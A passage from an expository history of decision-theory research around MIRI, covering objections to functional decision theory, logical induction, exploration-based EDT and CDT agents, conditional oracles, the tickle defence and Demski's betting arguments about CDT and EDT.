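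Yudkowsky and Soares's *cosmic ray problem* tests conditional probabilities more directly. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had hit her, so an EDT agent expects that choice to leave her $900 worse off. She takes the $1, which confirms her belief. CDT and FDT agents ignore the correlation and take the $100. The example depends on the agent starting with an odd belief about herself, but nothing in EDT's formula would correct that belief.

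### Why Dai declined to be a co-author

*MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between people at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes an earlier comment by Soares on why the FDT paper doesn't call the theory UDT or cite Dai much. Soares recalled that Dai wanted to keep conditional probabilities, through "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution", and declined to be listed as a co-author partly because the paper focused on causal graphs instead. Soares added that he didn't want to put words in Dai's mouth.

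Soares had tried to leave room for Dai's approach in the paper. A footnote gives an evidential version of FDT, which chooses the a that maximises

E(U | FDT(P) = a)

This formula uses neither a graph nor surgery. But for every a except one, the sentence "FDT(P) = a" is logically false, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no definition of conditional probability that covered such sentences. FDT with a graph needed a way to find out which logical facts depend on which, while Dai's version needed a way to condition on logical falsehoods. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI participant in the 2021 exchange, said that the paper was meant to be neutral on the issue but had failed to make this clear.

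### How to measure success

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. He then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018). William MacAskill, another philosopher, posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong (MacAskill, 2019). *The Journal of Philosophy* did publish the Damascus paper (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

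Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more utility. They limit the claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They admit that they can't define fairness exactly. For example, if someone punishes whoever acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

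Schwarz replies that the result depends on how one counts. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. Someone who already faces this choice does much better by paying. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls refusing insane, since the agent can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

A commenter answered that the case is either impossible or rare. A perfect blackmailer would never have approached an FDT agent, and an imperfect one would approach FDT agents less often than CDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for a similar case, in which the demand is for $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, an agent who refuses loses $900 on average, and one who pays always loses $1,000. (With an error rate above 0.1%, an FDT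 agent pays.)

Schwarz accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he preferred to compare how agents do across a wide range of problems, regardless of how they came to face them. He also thought that an engineer could get the same benefits from a CDT agent by changing what it wants. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail, and one that cares about its twin would cooperate with it. Changing an agent's desires might work as engineering, but it doesn't tell a selfish agent what to do.

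MacAskill makes the same objection more starkly in his best-known example. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect how anyone treats you later.

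CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because if its procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if you know for certain what each act will lead to, you should choose the act with the best result.

FDT's defenders answer that the choice should be judged by the odds stated in the problem. Before the prediction, someone disposed to take Left had one chance in 10²⁴ of facing the bomb, and someone disposed to take Right was almost certain to lose $100. Left is the better disposition unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. On this view, objecting that the bomb is really there is like calling a good bet foolish because it lost, but a gambler bets before seeing the dice, while the person facing the bomb still has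 to choose.

In Schwarz's *Procreation* case, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather live miserably than not exist. You think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have been born, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. The commenter replied that if every generation's choice matched the last, the case would lead to an infinite regress, and that if the match were only probable, FDT would still make the agent more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

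In all three cases, the FDT agent gives weight to possibilities that its observations have ruled out. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to update on observations, as it was with the counterfactual mugging. Someone who rejects every logical counterfactual could still take Left by choosing the policy that was best before the prediction.

MacAskill also asks what FDT is supposed to evaluate. Chess players win by checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, so a good rule for deciding can differ from the standard of success. Similarly, FDT might be a good decision procedure even if some of the acts it recommends are wrong. Defenders reply that FDT evaluates the output of an algorithm for a given input, wherever the algorithm runs. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas a CDT agent that expects Newcomb-like problems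 would rewrite itself to stop using CDT for them. Some causal decision theorists agree that the agent would do this and see nothing irrational in it.

### Supposing the impossible

Other objections concern the logical counterfactual itself. Schwarz starts with the principle of explosion. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows. If an FDT agent did the same, then on the supposition that it takes both boxes, box B would be both empty and full. Schwarz draws out two further difficulties:

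- **Probability.** An agent that supposes a false output, but remains certain of basic arithmetic, is certain of premises that rule out its own supposition. Its probabilities no longer obey the usual laws, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't simply take over Joyce's mathematical foundation for CDT, as they had claimed they could.
- **Scope.** Suppose that FDT returned something different in one problem. Would its output in a second problem stay the same? If not, an agent might choose an act because of the advantages of choosing some other act somewhere else.

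Schwarz wondered why the supposition had to be impossible. An agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary claim that might be true or false. He found no explanation in the paper for why the agent must remain certain that it follows FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that CDT agents imagine impossible things too, because they change the act while holding the decision function's output fixed. Schwarz disagreed, saying that when he imagines taking one box, he imagines that his decision function returned "one box". On probability, FDT's defenders could point to logical induction, which gives sensible probabilities to an agent that hasn't worked out everything its beliefs imply. But logical induction had so far produced only conditionals, which are closer to Dai's approach than to FDT's graph.

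MacAskill thought that without an account of these counterfactuals, FDT was a "promissory note". When he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines one without our laws of physics, and probably without atoms or anything of value. Yudkowsky had offered an answer in his earlier work on TDT, where he argued that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. But the two theories aren't on a par, because Pearl had explained how to infer a causal graph from evidence, a point Yudkowsky and Soares make themselves.

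The gap affects even Newcomb's problem, because a predictor doesn't have to simulate the player. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or she might have painted a box in the player's favourite colour. If FDT treats these as mere correlations, an FDT agent takes both boxes in most versions of the problem meant to motivate the theory. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's supporters could accept this. MacAskill replied that the case for taking one box had never seemed to depend on how the prediction was made.

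He also imagined a series of cases that begins with a simple physical cause, like the smoking lesion, and gradually makes it more complicated until it becomes a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change must make an FDT agent take one box instead of two. This objection is weaker, because any theory that compares expected utilities has such thresholds. A small change in causal structure can also change a CDT agent's choice.

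### Which algorithm is a machine running?

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might work like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the calculator adds the numbers and returns the negative of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right. If so, whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem ran your algorithm, and therefore what an FDT agent should do, depends on how someone chooses to interpret her simulation.

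MacAskill points out that, on most philosophical accounts of when a physical process carries out a computation, very many processes carry out very many computations at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the structure of the agent's algorithm. If the algorithm returned something else, the economy would be different too, and the agent would have to consider this when deciding about the boxes.

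Defenders of FDT agree that this is a serious problem and that a good account of computation should rule out such matches. They add that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computation a brain is running has the same problem, because that view also requires a fact about which computation the brain is running.

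## 2016–2019: agents that learn probabilities for logical facts

Dai's evidential approach needed probabilities for mathematical facts, such as a program's own output, and for years nobody had a satisfactory way to assign them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a program that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about what other programs will return. It revises those probabilities as it computes.

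Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose φ is true. In ordinary logic, a true sentence follows from any sentence, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Under the laws of probability, a sentence is at least as likely as any sentence that implies it. A reasoner who obeys these laws must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if they haven't calculated any digits of pi.

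### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as the prices of shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true. The definition has four parts:

- A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might list everything that PA can prove in at most n characters.
- A *market* sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, every day.
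- A *trader* is a program that turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. It must be efficiently computable, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously as prices change.
- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible net worth has a floor but no ceiling over time. "Possible" covers every way of assigning true and false to sentences that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out.

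A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. For example, it can't keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, because a trader could exploit that price by buying one share a day. If the proof appeared on day t, the trader would have risked at most 50 cents times t. Every later share would cost 50 cents and immediately be worth $1, so the profit would grow without limit.

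The criterion relaxes an older test of rational belief, which requires that nobody can make a *Dutch book* against you. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable to you but together guarantee you a loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that the older test is too strict for any real reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't can use it to offer bets that guarantee the reasoner a loss. A logical inductor has to withstand only bookmakers with limited computing time, and the 2016 paper proves that a program can do this for any deductive process.

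Traders push prices towards the truth before the proofs arrive. For example, a slow program might always return 0, 1 or 2 even though PA can't prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each input, because a proof can trace the program's run to the end. If the price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" kept dropping below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. So the price on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even if the program won't finish running on input n until long after day n. Where no fast trader can find a pattern, prices settle on the frequency with which such statements are true. For large n, "the nth digit of pi is a 7" costs about 10 cents if the digits really are hard to predict.

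The continuity rule lets an inductor learn its own current probabilities. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or more, no price would be stable. Traders who must adjust their orders smoothly pass through a price at which they neither buy nor sell, and the market can settle there. This self-knowledge has a large and partly unwelcome effect on agents built from inductors.

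While it deliberates, such an agent can assign probabilities to sentences about its own output, as it does to other logical sentences. It can divide the probability of "I take the $10 and end up with $10" by the probability of "I take the $10" to get the conditional probability of ending up with $10 if it takes the $10. It therefore doesn't need a theorem of the form "if I do this, I get that".

Garrabrant and colleagues did not promise that these conditional probabilities would be sensible for acts the agent never takes. In 1993, before Fermat's last theorem had a proof, a mathematician could have explained what its being false would imply about elliptic curves. Once it was proved, anything followed from its being false. An inductor probably assigns reasonable conditional probabilities before the proof arrives, but its probability that the theorem is false still tends to zero. Garrabrant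 and colleagues had no guarantee about what happens to probabilities conditional on such a statement, and they listed this as an open problem. The same problem arises for an agent's output, which is also a decidable fact. They also called the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it uses its resources inefficiently and nobody can say in advance how long it will take to learn anything.

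### Agents that experiment on themselves

Researchers around MIRI soon tried the obvious construction, a logical inductor plus EDT's formula. In round n, the agent picks the act a with the highest value of

E(utility | I do a)

where the expectation comes from an inductor that has run for n steps. To keep the probability of every act above zero, the agent explores. It explores whenever a certain sentence is true, and the sentence says that its own price is below ε, a small number such as 0.01. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it; if it were clearly higher, they would sell. The price therefore stays near ε, and the agent can't foresee its own exploration any better than that.

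A second version was meant to be CDT. It uses

E(utility | I do a, and I am exploring)

so it judges each act by what happened when it took that act more or less at random. The idea is the same as in a medical trial, where random assignment breaks the link between taking a drug and being the sort of patient who would ask for it.

Demski tried both agents on the standard problems, and neither behaved as its name suggested. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the large box is worth 10 and passing up the small one costs 1. The predictor uses the same inductor as the agent. It fills the large box with probability p, where p is the agent's own current probability that it will take one box. The second row replaces this predictor with one that knows the act exactly:

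| What the predictor knows | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only p | 10p − 1 | 10p | Take both |
| The act itself | 9 | 0 | Take one |

In the first row, the agent already knows p, because an inductor knows its own probabilities. Its action therefore gives no further evidence about the box, and taking both boxes earns 1 more for every value of p. So even the EDT agent learns to take both. As a result, p falls to the agent's exploration rate and the agent earns almost nothing, while an agent that reliably took one box would get 9.

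The evidential argument for one-boxing used the figure of 99%, the predictor's record. But that record is relevant to an agent only if its act tells it something about the prediction that it didn't know. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski stated the general rule. An EDT agent may take one box at first, depending on the beliefs it starts with. If the predictor knows no more about the act than the agent does, the agent eventually learns to take both. If the predictor knows more, it learns to take one. An agent that learns causes by experiment does the same, because whenever it randomly takes one box, it finds the million there. No experiment of its own could show it that the box doesn't respond to its act. (Demski granted that some people would dispute this way of learning about causes.)

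The CDT version also pays the XOR blackmailer. Suppose the disaster costs 2 and the blackmailer demands 1. Whenever the agent has received a letter and randomly paid, there was no disaster, so it lost 1. Whenever it has received a letter and randomly refused, there was a disaster, so it lost 2. It concludes that paying is better. These trials are misleading because the blackmailer foresaw what the agent would randomly do.

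### What exploration can't teach

An exploring agent learns from actions it would not normally choose. If the environment treats exploration differently from deliberate choice, the agent draws the wrong conclusion about what would happen if it chose those actions deliberately. For example, suppose an agent habitually takes both boxes and faces a predictor who knows only its habits. When it experiments with taking only the large box, it nearly always finds that box empty, so it never learns how well habitual one-boxers do. The troll at the bridge deliberately exploits the same weakness by blowing up the bridge when the agent explores. Demski's argument that the two agents usually behave alike therefore excludes such environments by assumption.

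A perfect predictor can prevent an agent from ever getting evidence about what an action would lead to. Demski (2019), in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, considers the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees a full box only if it will then take just that box. If the inductor has a rich trader who bets that taking both boxes would be a catastrophe, the agent always takes one and never tests the bet. If the rich trader instead bets that taking both would be wonderful, the agent's policy is to take both, so it sees a full box only in rounds when it is about to explore by taking one. In either case, the agent becomes almost certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full one, even though its deliberate policy in the second case is to take both.

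An agent that explores by a chicken rule takes any act to which it assigns a probability below ε. If such an agent kept seeing full boxes, it would become nearly certain of taking one box, so the rule would make it take both. The predictor would foresee this, so the agent sees a few full boxes and then none for the rest of its life. With the blackmailer, the same rule can lead the agent to refuse to pay, which is the right act, but for what Demski considered a terrible reason. If disasters are rarer than exploration, an agent that often paid would be nearly certain of paying each time a letter came, and the rule would then make it refuse.

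*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* reports a related difficulty in *asymptotic decision theory*, another design from this line of work. An agent using this theory estimates an act's value by inserting the act into a model of the problem. When two such agents played chicken, this estimate differed systematically from the expected utility conditional on taking the act. The conditional estimate was more accurate, but the agent couldn't simply switch to it, because it may be nonsense for an act the agent almost certainly won't take.

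### Conditional probabilities as limits

Jessica Taylor, who had worked on logical induction with Garrabrant, found a way to get sensible conditional probabilities without exploration. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, she started from the observation that the bad outcome in the five-and-ten problem depends on the agent being certain it will take the $5. An EDT agent with that certainty can believe anything about what would happen if it took the $10. If it gave taking the $10 even a one-in-a-trillion chance, its conditional estimates would be exactly right.

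Her agent consults a *conditional oracle*, an imaginary device that compares conditional probabilities and can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle themselves. Taylor allows its answers to be random, and counts getting the $10 as a win and getting the $5 as a loss. The construction then works roughly as follows:

1. Consider the cases in which every possible pattern of oracle answers has some positive probability. In each of them, the agent takes each bill with some positive probability.
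2. The chance of winning is then 1 given that the agent takes the $10 and 0 given that it takes the $5. An accurate oracle tells the agent to take the $10.
3. Accept an oracle only if it describes its own behaviour accurately and is also a limit of cases like these.
4. The answer doesn't change in the limit, so the agent takes the $10 with probability 1.

Taylor proved that an acceptable oracle always exists. Game theorists use a similar device, the *trembling-hand equilibrium*, in which a strategy must be the limit of strategies that make sense when every player might slip. She called her theory "major progress" because the earlier solutions she knew of had all used counterfactuals. She acknowledged that hers also uses them in a sense, since the nearby cases in which the agent slips serve as counterfactuals.

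Correlated slips can lead the agent to choose badly. Taylor handled choices among three acts by splitting the agent into two parts that decide in turn, and later noticed that this can fail. Suppose the first part chooses between a utility of 0 and handing over to the second part, which chooses between ½ and 1. In one stable outcome, the first part hands over and the second takes ½, because in the nearby cases its taking 1 goes together with the first part's slipping and taking 0. This threat affects the choice even though it has probability zero and would be irrational to carry out. Taylor thought this a serious problem for any task with several steps, and for several agents working towards the same goal. The agent also judges its options by cases in which its source of information, the nearby oracle, is slightly wrong about itself.

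### What a craving already tells you

An agent that knows its own leanings takes both boxes against an equally informed predictor, and for the same reason it smokes. Philosophers call this reply to the smoking lesion the *tickle defence*. A lesion that makes people smoke has to work through something, presumably a craving, and the smoker can feel it. Let q be her probability of cancer given the craving. If the craving is the lesion's only route to smoking, then smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion, and q is the same whatever she does. With the payoffs used earlier, EDT's values are:

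Smoke: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Refrain: (1 − q) × $1,000,000

She smokes. Statisticians say that the craving *screens off* the lesion from the act. The defence fails if the lesion also influences her choice in a way she can't detect, because smoking would then still be evidence that she has the lesion.

Demski also objected to the example, which the Alignment Forum article *Smoking Lesion* calls "needlessly confusing". The story stipulates that people with the lesion smoke more. But if they are all EDT agents who refrain from smoking when they hear the story, they don't smoke more, and the correlation that was supposed to deter them doesn't exist.

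The tickle defence generalises to causal graphs in which observations lead to the agent's beliefs and those beliefs alone lead to its act, provided that the agent knows its own beliefs and every act has a nonzero probability. CDT cuts the arrow from the beliefs to the act to remove misleading correlations. But once the agent knows its beliefs, its act is no longer evidence about anything upstream, so there is no such correlation to remove, and CDT and EDT agree. An agent built on a logical inductor comes close to meeting these conditions, which is why the two agents above behaved so much alike.

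The exception is a predictor who knows more about the act than the agent does. Demski proposed to remove this exception by counting anything as an effect of the act if learning it would change the agent's probability for that act. Under this rule, CDT also takes one box against a perfect predictor and stays in Damascus when Death can foresee everything. The rule is more a stipulation of the agreement than an explanation of it, and Demski described the whole structure as far from watertight.

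Garrabrant accepted the tickle defence for ideal reasoners. In the 2021 exchange he said that EDT and CDT recommend different actions to an updateless agent only if the agent has "some weird non-Bayesian epistemics", and that all real agents do. He considered EDT correct in principle, and CDT uglier but possibly better at getting the right answer when an agent's beliefs are faulty.

These arguments removed much of the standard case against EDT. They also weakened an argument its supporters had always made, that EDT agents get the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, because an EDT agent with good self-knowledge often doesn't get it.

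### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski wanted to know whether any argument for CDT still held. XOR blackmail didn't settle the question, because an updateless EDT agent refuses to pay. So he designed a "steelman" version of the smoking lesion problem that blocks the tickle defence.

A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1, the cost of the cigarettes. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. All robots value being destroyed at −100. Each robot uses its own preferences to calculate what its acts are worth, but the part of it that holds beliefs can't access those preferences or watch the calculation, so that part learns what the robot likes only from what the robot does.

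Suppose that the robots follow EDT and smoke at random with a small probability ε. The indifferent robots never smoke otherwise. If the smoke-lovers also smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of anything, so they would want to smoke. If they all smoked, it would be an almost certain sign of death, so they would want to stop. The balance lies where smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 times as often as random exploration alone would make them. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, and the two options are worth the same to it:

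Smoke: 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50

Refrain: −0.5 × 100 = −50

So the robots that love smoking almost never smoke, and the hunter destroys them anyway. CDT robots of the same kind would smoke. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't obviously help, because there is no earlier point at which the robot knew little enough to avoid the problem. A commenter pointed out that a robot could do better if its policy could consult its real preferences, but this gets complicated because wanting such a policy is itself evidence of what the robot likes.

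Demski admitted that this was a bad way to build an agent. Johannes Treutlein then showed that the same design can also make CDT perform badly. In his variant, the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 but then makes it ill, which subtracts 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. An indifferent robot would never smoke, so an EDT smoke-lover concludes that if it smokes, it is a smoke-lover, the hunter will come, and smoking is worth 10. It therefore smokes. A CDT robot doesn't count its act as evidence, so it gives the hunter a 50% chance of coming, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and refrains. Another commenter thought the CDT robot was right, given what it knew, and that the example seems to favour smoking only because people imagine noticing their own desire to smoke, which these robots can't do.

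Treutlein's example and some other considerations almost persuaded Demski to give up on CDT. He came to think that EDT wrongly treats evidence as influence, and that CDT avoids this mistake but ignores the evidence. He next proposed choosing an act that still has the best causal consequences after you account for what choosing it reveals about you. He soon recognised this as *ratifiability*, a condition the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had introduced to make EDT behave more like CDT. It permits the smoke-lovers to smoke in both stories, but in Treutlein's it equally permits them to refrain, and Demski found no good way to choose between acts that both meet the condition. In other problems, no single act meets it and the agent has to randomise.

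### Doubting what you see

Demski had been treating updatelessness as a separate problem from counterfactuals. He thought conditional probabilities were good enough as counterfactuals, and that when an agent using them did badly, it was because the agent had updated. He changed his mind because of the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees a full box and trusts what it sees must give probability zero to taking both boxes, and it then can't learn through exploration what taking both would lead to. The natural way out is for the agent to suspect that it is the predictor's simulation, in which case seeing a full box doesn't prove that the real box is full.

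Taylor had already worked out what follows if agents reason this way. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* describes an agent that moves through a series of states and acts only on what it sees in the current one, with no memory of earlier states. A predictor's simulation is another state in which the agent sees the same thing. To judge which state it is in, the agent uses the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), which weights each state by the number of times the agent expects to be in it.

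The counterfactual mugging shows how this works if Omega predicts by simulation. An agent that hears the request for $100 could be the real one after heads or the simulated one after tails, and the two have equal weight. Paying costs $100 in the first case and brings in $10,000 in the second. A CDT agent that reasons this way therefore pays, and it values paying at $4,950, just as an agent that never updated would.

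Taylor proved that the policy UDT follows, which is the one that is best from the start, never picks an action when CDT with SIA prefers another. Suppose that after some observation the policy sometimes picks b although CDT with SIA prefers a. Shifting a little probability from b to a changes the agent's expected utility at the start by the advantage of a over b in each state that matches the observation, multiplied by the number of times the agent expects to be in that state. Those numbers are the SIA weights, so the total change is positive and the original policy wasn't the best.

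The converse is false. A comment on Demski's 2019 post gives the example of a driver who can't tell two motorway exits apart. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. A driver whose policy is to leave can be sure of being at the first exit. If they drove on just this once, they would leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1. So CDT with SIA approves of leaving, although the best policy is never to leave.

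Caspar Oesterheld gave a matching argument for EDT. It uses a different rule, the *self-sampling assumption*, which divides the probability of each possible history among the moments in that history when the agent makes the observation. An EDT agent also assumes that it acts the same way at all of those moments, and the two effects cancel. Oesterheld noted that the argument covers only agents who make the same observation, and that it fails if EDT agents also consider correlations between agents who see different things.

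Based on these results, Demski suggested in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that the three theories were really the same. Dai pointed out that they differ in how well separate copies of an agent can coordinate, with copies coordinating best under UDT 1.0, less well under the EDT version, and worst under the CDT version. Demski added this correction to the post. He later wrote that he no longer endorsed the direction the post advocates, though he stood by most of its observations.

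The equivalence also requires someone to have written down the states, including the simulated ones. A logical inductor can't do this for its own reasoning. If one of its traders calculates a digit of pi, the inductor simply learns the digit, and it can't represent the possibility that it is a simulation in which Omega has tampered with the calculation. Taylor, too, said it wasn't clear how to extend her result to problems such as agent simulates predictor, where an agent has to disregard some of its own conclusions.

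UDT also makes its choices using one fixed set of prior beliefs, whereas an inductor's beliefs change and improve every day. Demski had spent much of his effort looking for a suitable fixed set, but by 2019 he thought this was probably hopeless. He hoped instead that an agent could learn to act updatelessly. Such an agent can run its own code on observations it hasn't made to find out what it would do. It can also notice that a full box never appears in rounds when it would have taken both boxes. This gives it evidence about an act it never performs, but Demski couldn't turn this into a working algorithm.

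## 2019–2021: betting arguments for evidential expectations

In mid-2017, Demski began to examine his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality and found grounds to reject all of them, according to *CDT=EDT?*, the note that introduces a series of his posts. He then argued that CDT and EDT agree in the cases he cared about most. In January 2019 he added that they ought to agree because an agent can lose money if they don't.

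The argument compares two estimates an agent can make of an act's utility. The *conditional expectation* is the utility the agent expects after adding "I do this act" to its beliefs. The *counterfactual expectation* is the utility the agent assigns when it imagines doing the act, by whatever method. An EDT agent chooses by conditional expectations. Demski used "CDT" for any theory that chooses by counterfactual expectations, whether or not they are based on physical causes, so TDT counts as a kind of CDT here.

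### A contract that loses its value during the choice

*Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), Demski's first sketch of the argument, uses Death in Damascus. The CDT agent goes to each city with 50% probability and, because it treats Death's location as fixed, gives itself an even chance of survival. A bookmaker offers a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent must choose a city and accept or refuse the bet in a single act. Its counterfactual expectation for the bet is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts.

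Once the agent has acted, it has no choice left to evaluate and goes back to its ordinary beliefs, which imply that Death is waiting. The bookmaker offers it 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent expects never to have to pay, so it accepts again. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and the agent has paid 1 and received 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. It could foresee the second trade, but refusing the side bet wouldn't have stopped the bookmaker from offering it.

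A commenter called Diffractor objected that this worked only because of something special about Damascus, and tried the same trick on the cosmic ray problem. Suppose that going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray subtracts 1,000. The agent nearly always goes left, so going right would be a sign that a ray had hit it. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is therefore −10, while its conditional expectation is −1,010. To exploit the difference, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right, perhaps by offering a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray hits it. But that bet makes going right worth 1, which is better than going left, so going right is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray and the two expectations no longer differ.

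Demski replied that the bets should be too small to change which act is best. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the bookmaker can charge the agent one millionth for a contract that pays 2 if a ray hits the agent and it goes right. The contract is worth about two millionths, so the agent buys it. While the agent is choosing to go left, it treats going right as impossible, so it sells the contract back for a tenth of a millionth, at a small but certain loss.

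In October 2020 Demski turned this into a general recipe. Let c be the agent's counterfactual expectation for some act a, let e be its conditional expectation for the same act, and suppose that c is the larger:

1. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers it a contract for a price of 2d. If the agent does a, the contract pays c minus whatever utility the agent gets. Otherwise it pays nothing.
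2. The agent isn't choosing yet, so it values the contract by its ordinary probabilities, at P(a) × (c − e). This is positive, so if d is small enough the agent buys.
3. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for d. Every act now comes in two versions, one in which the agent keeps the contract and one in which it sells.
4. When the agent considers doing a, it uses its counterfactual expectation, so the contract is worth c − c = 0. When it considers any other act, the contract pays nothing. Selling is better in both cases.
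5. The agent has paid 2d and received d, so it has lost d.

If e is larger than c, the contract pays the agent's utility minus c, and the rest is the same.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $1, the large box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. A CDT agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it will take only the large box. Its counterfactual expectation for doing so is 10 cents, because it treats the large box as 1% likely to be full, but its conditional expectation is $10. If a contract pays the agent's winnings minus 10 cents when the agent takes only the large box, the agent values it at 1% of $9.90, or 9.9 cents. The agent buys the contract for 2 cents and sells it back for 1 cent while making its decision.

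The bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent will do, and uses only numbers that the agent also has. The agent observes nothing between the two trades that could justify a change of mind. Even if it did learn something, Demski argued, an agent that knows it will sell the contract whatever it learns shouldn't buy it.

### What the recipe assumes

The betting argument works only if the act has a probability above zero. If the CDT agent is certain that it will take both boxes, the contract is worthless and the agent never buys it. Demski accepted this limit, though he thought realistic agents are seldom certain what they will do. The bookmaker's profit also shrinks as the act becomes less probable. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses, so it might keep a large gap between its two expectations for acts it hardly ever takes.

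One reader asked where the probability above zero comes from. If it comes from exploration, the agent may intend to take both boxes while a random device makes it take one 1% of the time. The agent then sells the contract when it takes both boxes, but in those cases the contract would have paid nothing anyway. When the device makes it take one box, it may still hold the contract and collect, so it has no guaranteed loss. Demski answered that CDT is supposed to advise every kind of agent, including one that explores, and that it still advises anyone about to take one box to sell. This reply keeps an objection to CDT's advice but gives up the claim that the agent is sure to lose. The argument works better for an agent that is uncertain only because it hasn't finished thinking.

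The argument also assumes that the bets change nothing else. The agent mustn't think that buying the contract will affect its later choice, and splitting each act in two mustn't change how likely the agent is to do it. Demski pointed out that ordinary Dutch books rely on similar assumptions, and that multiplying the payments by 0.001 makes these assumptions more plausible. He conceded that this wasn't completely convincing, since different laws of probability might apply to things an agent can influence, but he didn't know what those laws would be.

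A defender of CDT could also object that everyone already knew CDT agents disagree with their later selves, and that EDT agents do too. Demski answered that EDT agents do so only where the payoff depends on what they would have done in other circumstances, as in the counterfactual mugging. If payoffs depend only on the acts an EDT agent takes, choosing an act changes nothing on the branches where the agent doesn't take it, so its earlier and later selves rank its acts the same way. Ordinary Newcomb's problem meets this condition, and CDT agents disagree with their later selves even there.

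The argument is also a problem for theories that alignment researchers preferred to CDT. If a predictor is good but knows less than the agent about what the agent will do, the agent's conditional expectations favour taking both boxes. A TDT agent must then either take both or have expectations that a bookmaker can exploit. Demski called this result unfortunate.

Demski's interpretation of the result changed between the two versions. In the 2019 sketch he concluded that CDT should equal EDT, which would require causality to include logical connections between decisions. By October 2020 he said that the argument did not favour EDT over CDT, because an agent's counterfactual expectations can match its conditional ones without either being calculated from the other.

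### Buying an empty box

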